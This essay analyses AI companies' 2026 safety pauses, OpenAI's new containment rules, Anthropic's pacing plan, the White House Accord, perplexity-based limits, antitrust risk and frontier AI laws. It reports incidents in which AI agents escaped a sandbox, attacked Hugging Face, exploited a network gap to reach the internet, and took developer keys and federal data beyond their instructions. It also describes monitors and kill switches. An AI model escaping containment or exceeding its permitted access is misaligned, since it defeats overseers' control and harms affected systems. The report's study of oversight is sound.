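| 20 July | Staff use of a model built for long tasks | The model got around its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it | Access returned weeks later with new monitoring |
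| 18 August | Research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI cleared them one by one |
| 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | The attack, and early evidence about a new model, Astra | After two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| Late September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | An agent reached the internet | 1 October, after OpenAI had closed the gap |

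Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI also pointed to Astra, a model that had no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

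Forlini notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model at the Critical level until it had worked out further safeguards. OpenAI did not have those safeguards ready for much of its work on Astra, and it kept many of those runs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. This is good evidence that a voluntary commitment can still matter when keeping it delays a company's work. OpenAI did not cite its exception for rivals' dangerous models in the August announcement either.

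The Financial Times also reported that month that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Forlini also reported that work on customer products continued during the pause. Because the company had delayed future models without giving up much current revenue, the pause was a limited test of its willingness to put caution ahead of growth.

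### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent practising web searches in training sent a question to a public chatbot. It should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found and used a gap in the system that matches website names to addresses. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞. Staff stopped the job after about two and a half hours.

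That response was slow by OpenAI's own standard. The August announcement said that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert had top priority, staff took about five times that long to respond.

OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but the full pause was probably shorter. The company said it had stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest, according to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates that wider decision to Friday 25 September, which would make the full pause about six days long, not eleven.

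Hours before it halted training that Friday, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Some had found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Others had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being instructed to. OpenAI may have needed the five days to understand the gap in its network, but it may also have acted more broadly because of the publicity.

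### The rules that followed

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation. OpenAI had already written one for the September run. The company admitted that it had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that the monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the second held.

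OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the new rules on 18 November. They cover three stages (research, use by employees and public release), and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to make its models safe. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the isolated environment.

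The system now automatically pauses a job if its model reaches the internet, so staff don't have to spend two hours deciding whether to pause it. A central "Control Room" can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's program has no off switch. Frontier research models also stop if the Control Room fails. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach, and reports that it had delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company was not yet ready to meet its own safety standards.

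The rules for restarting are less developed. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, criticises how OpenAI handled the pause disclosed on 20 July because the company restored access to the model without a formal standard. The closest proposal it identifies, by Alaga and Schuett, would set a higher bar for restarting than for stopping, but does not define which safeguards would be adequate. In September OpenAI said in advance that it would restart only after closing the gap and attacking the system again to check the fix. This was an improvement, but the company still judged for itself whether it had met those conditions.

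Outsiders may not be able to check that judgement. Altman had promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but the pilot programme OpenAI announced in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### The postponed share offering

Altman also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. *保安全还是保速度？* (吕, 2026) reports that he announced the decision in September, stressed the risks of AI, and then said OpenAI now prepared a full safety plan before any experiment likely to make its models much more capable. The agent reached the internet about a week later.

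Safety was probably not the only reason for the delay. *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* (정, 2026) pointed out that the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was considering a delay because of its valuation. That was before the attack on Hugging Face and before Altman's public calls for a slower pace. Safety and valuation also became harder to separate after July, because an attack by a company's own models exposes it to lawsuits and may lower the price investors will pay. Anthropic went ahead with its offering that autumn while also calling for a slowdown, so concern about safety did not by itself rule out selling shares.

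David Sacks, who advised the White House on science and technology, said that nobody should pretend the companies' motives for slowing down were altruistic. 정 describes one possible motive, saving on training while still earning money from existing products. This explains an industry-wide slowdown better than it explains OpenAI's own pauses, because rivals kept training while OpenAI stopped, and OpenAI said its new security measures had come at "great cost".

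### Why OpenAI paused

Fear of another incident explains the pauses better than the nonprofit structure, staff pressure or outside pressure does. Each pause followed a containment failure. The one disclosed on 20 July is especially strong evidence because OpenAI withdrew the model from its own staff before the public knew of any problem. The Preparedness Framework probably made the August pause broader, since Astra would have needed stronger safeguards even without the attack.

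The foundation's role in the pauses is less clear. Its committee has the power to stop a release, but OpenAI's August announcement mentions neither the foundation nor the committee. The committee may have pressed for a pause in private, and its existence may have made managers more careful. But OpenAI's leadership could have ordered the same pauses under an ordinary corporate structure.

OpenAI's employees forced the board to reverse itself in 2023, but there is little sign that they forced these pauses. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, publicly supported the August pause and wanted tools for coordinating pauses between companies and countries. His support must have made the decision easier, but he was speaking for management.

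Outside pressure probably had more influence on the second pause than on the first. By September lawmakers and technical experts were calling for a slowdown, and OpenAI had just had to warn federal agencies about its agents. But President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so federal policy gave OpenAI little reason to stop. The company may have hoped that pausing voluntarily would prevent stricter rules.

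State law had already begun to affect OpenAI's voluntary rules. In May OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices met California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European code of practice. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for OpenAI, but the company would now break the law if it ignored its own framework.

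California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, more than six weeks after the second pause ended, so the lawsuit cannot have caused that pause. His investigations might have contributed to it, though he accuses OpenAI of obstructing them, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about safety. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, which he had agreed a year earlier to leave in control of the company. He wants a court to order safeguards, which OpenAI could not then relax on its own if a rival moved ahead.

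## The 2026 proposals for shared limits on AI development

Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed some of their own work in 2026, but both argued that the whole industry should slow down together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan for this on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. His second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

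He did not propose to stop training. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because those models could not deceive people or attack computers well enough for researchers to learn much from studying them. Today's models can, and he thinks an extra year or two to study them before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger.

The plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had begun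 work. By then he had turned the plan into principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development.

The other two steps depend on the evaluators, because rivals have little reason to trust a promise to slow down that they cannot check. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. But a bank supervisor can order a bank to change its conduct, while an evaluator such as the nonprofit METR has only the powers the company grants it. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) also reports concern that some evaluators have close ties to the companies and share funders with them.

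### Who agreed and who refused

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably within days to Amodei's call for pacing, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Their support committed them to little at that point, because Amodei had not said how fast was too fast. In July, 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had already backed an earlier call for pacing.

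President Trump refused to slow AI down, writing that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Mark Zuckerberg also saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. In *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes him as arguing that people will not want agents that ignore their instructions, so companies "have a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned". Zuckerberg added that Meta had delayed its agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same.

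The delay of Muse supports Zuckerberg's argument, and he is probably right about agents that fail the people who pay for them. But customers' wishes don't protect anyone else. The fraudsters who advertised on Facebook were customers too, and Meta's software worked well for them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, mostly through a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell, so no customer could have punished the company by refusing to use the model.

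Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected both a slowdown and new laws. He thinks a company that notices a problem should pause and fix it, and that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". This works only if the company notices in time, and California alleges that OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of its agents. Huang also has a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, since AI companies that train fewer models would probably buy fewer Nvidia chips.

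Employees of the leading companies are less confident than Huang. On 24 November Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

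Axios did not measure how common these fears were, and the employees most worried about a model may be the most willing to talk to a reporter. Still, the report fits what Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, told Mills about his talks to current staff at AI companies. He described a continuous internal argument over whether they should stop and whether they were "the good guys". The market argument also covers little, because a company could keep a model internal and use it to speed up its research for months before any customer could judge it.

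### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. On this view, established companies exaggerate the dangers of AI so that governments will adopt rules that only those companies can afford to follow. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups.

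The blogger Scott Alexander replied to this kind of charge a year later in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He points out that people with nothing to gain are just as worried. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Several researchers, probably including Jacob Coxon, have also given up shares worth a lot of money to warn about AI.

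Alexander's other main argument is about timing, since Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligent AI in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he spoke publicly about the danger of an arms race and hoped that companies could cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to OpenAI's executives. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now the company's president, kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

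This is convincing evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell shares or block competitors, but it doesn't settle whether the rules he wants would also help Anthropic. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how rules that people support on moral grounds can also benefit others financially. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists sincerely supported and bootleggers profited from.

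It is therefore more useful to ask whom a particular rule would hurt. A limit on the most capable models would bind the leaders first and give everyone behind them time to catch up, which a leader would not normally want. But it would also spare the leaders some expensive training runs and make it harder for a newcomer to overtake them. Amodei's positions on state law and liability are easier to judge. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei also says that a company that complies with AI legislation should still be liable for harm it causes carelessly. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

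Karpf's criticism is more modest than Sacks's and harder to answer. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects to letting the head of the company that is winning the race decide how to regulate it.

### The White House Accord

The companies made their first shared agreement on 29 September, when six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of Musk's SpaceX. Zuckerberg and Huang joined this safety agreement two weeks after arguing against a slowdown.

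They could do so because the Accord does not slow anything down. It commits the companies to internal controls, internal and outside audits, and scrutiny by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House gave the companies until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls.

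The Accord does not create legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so a company that breaks it faces no set penalty. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Without that, the Federal Trade Commission could still pursue companies for deception, as with OpenAI's advertising principles, but a company that openly withdrew would risk little beyond bad publicity and the president's displeasure.

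The companies also choose their own auditors, who may hope to be hired again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of this in an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally picked and paid the firm that checked its pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI companies could copy this cheaply by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

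Sixteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, so there is already some evidence of how well such companies keep promises to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies' public conduct against those commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. The researchers could credit only what a company had disclosed, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so the scores probably understate actual compliance.

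Deadlines have slipped as well. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. That February, xAI published only a draft and said it would revise it within three months. It missed that deadline too and published the finished version in August.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

A limit on progress needs a measure of progress. In late November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers test it on text it has not seen and note the probability, *p*, that it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens:

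loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4, the same as if each had been one of four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity for every company's models.

Pachocki suggested that companies each adopt the same limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He also published OpenAI's scores, although competitors can see from them where the company stands. Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should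 be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

OpenAI's own scores show a weakness in the measure. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, but most of the improvement came after pretraining, when reinforcement learning taught models to reason through problems. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Such a limit would matter more now, because OpenAI's pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

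Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same objection in his reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also published Anthropic's scores. He compared several OpenAI models on an index of general capability, with figures that 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, repeat:

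| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat. A company can change its training so that its loss looks worse while the finished model is just as strong. Companies could also cheat on a capability index, but that is harder.

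He also worries that a rule restricting only pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practise tasks for rewards, and it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that rewarding measured work can draw effort away from work that isn't measured. Conversely, a limit on measured progress could push effort into whatever the limit doesn't cover.

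In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit by studying models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year's normal progress would take about 1.9 years under a limit, with a range of 1.3 to 2.9 years. That would be a useful delay by Amodei's standard. But Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, and those companies would have good reason to improve their other methods once pretraining was off limits.

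Kaplan called perplexity a far better measure than the computing power used in training, but wanted to combine it with measures of how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Companies would still have trouble comparing their scores, because perplexity depends on the test text and on how each model divides words into tokens. An evaluator with access to every company's models could reduce this problem by testing them all on the same secret text and scoring them per character, so the perplexity proposal also requires Amodei's first step.

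### The antitrust risk

American antitrust law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down together. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement not to build better products closely resembles one. Customers harmed by it could sue for three times their damages. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

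A good motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its rule against bidding for work on price by arguing to the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court held that the engineers could not justify the rule by claiming that competition itself was harmful, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

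Antitrust law is strict partly because companies have used cooperation to avoid improving safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce smog, and they settled without admitting the charge. If a court looked only at an agreement to hold back new technology, it could not easily tell the carmakers' purpose from Amodei's.

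Companies can legally do a lot without an exemption. Competitors often write common safety standards and tests, which courts usually accept unless they are a cover for restricting supply. Each company may also set a limit on its own, which may be why Pachocki proposed that companies adopt limits individually. But if executives first privately assured one another that they would all comply, a court could treat their separate announcements as an agreement.

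The government could remove most of this risk. The Defense Production Act allows it to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give participants a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also pass an exemption or impose the limit itself. The president's opposition to slowing AI makes sponsored agreements unlikely for now.

### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

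Binding rules avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its rivals. Three such laws apply to frontier models or soon will. They are California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
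| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test models, reduce serious risks and protect against theft |
| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
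| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In both American states, the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This weakens Sacks's complaint about start-ups, at least for these two laws.

None of the three laws limits how fast a company may improve its models. SB 53 makes a company follow its own safety framework but lets it rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have withdrawn its promise to pause without breaking the law. The EU's law is stronger because companies cannot exempt themselves from its duties, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. That power protects Europeans from models sold in the EU, but it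 gives the Commission much less control over a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

The penalties differ even more. By the end of 2025 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. A company with that much annual revenue could be fined up to about $600 million in Europe, but only up to about $1 million, or 26 minutes of revenue, for a single violation in California.

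New York has also weakened its law, and the EU has delayed part of its own. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act with penalties of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It kept its timetable for general-purpose models, but those already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

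The laws also rely on training compute, which Kaplan considers a much worse measure than perplexity. He wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models may not count as frontier models in California or New York, however capable they are. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably covers more of them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

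### Lobbying

Lobbying by AI companies is mixed evidence for regulatory capture, because most of the large ones have tried to weaken or stop binding rules. Time magazine reported that OpenAI lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act in 2023, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut down a dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic had asked for amendments that weakened the bill, and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year.

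The companies and their investors have since begun spending on elections. In August 2025, a political fund called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national rules over separate state laws. It soon singled out Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as an opponent. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group.

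Growth pressure explains this spending better than a plot to exaggerate danger does. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over the next five years, and the companies need to earn that money back. A company in that position gains when rules restrict its rivals instead of itself, so it may sincerely want a shared limit and still fight a law that applies to it first. Brockman was one of the first backers of Leading the Future, and 15 months later he signed OpenAI's proposal for shared limits.
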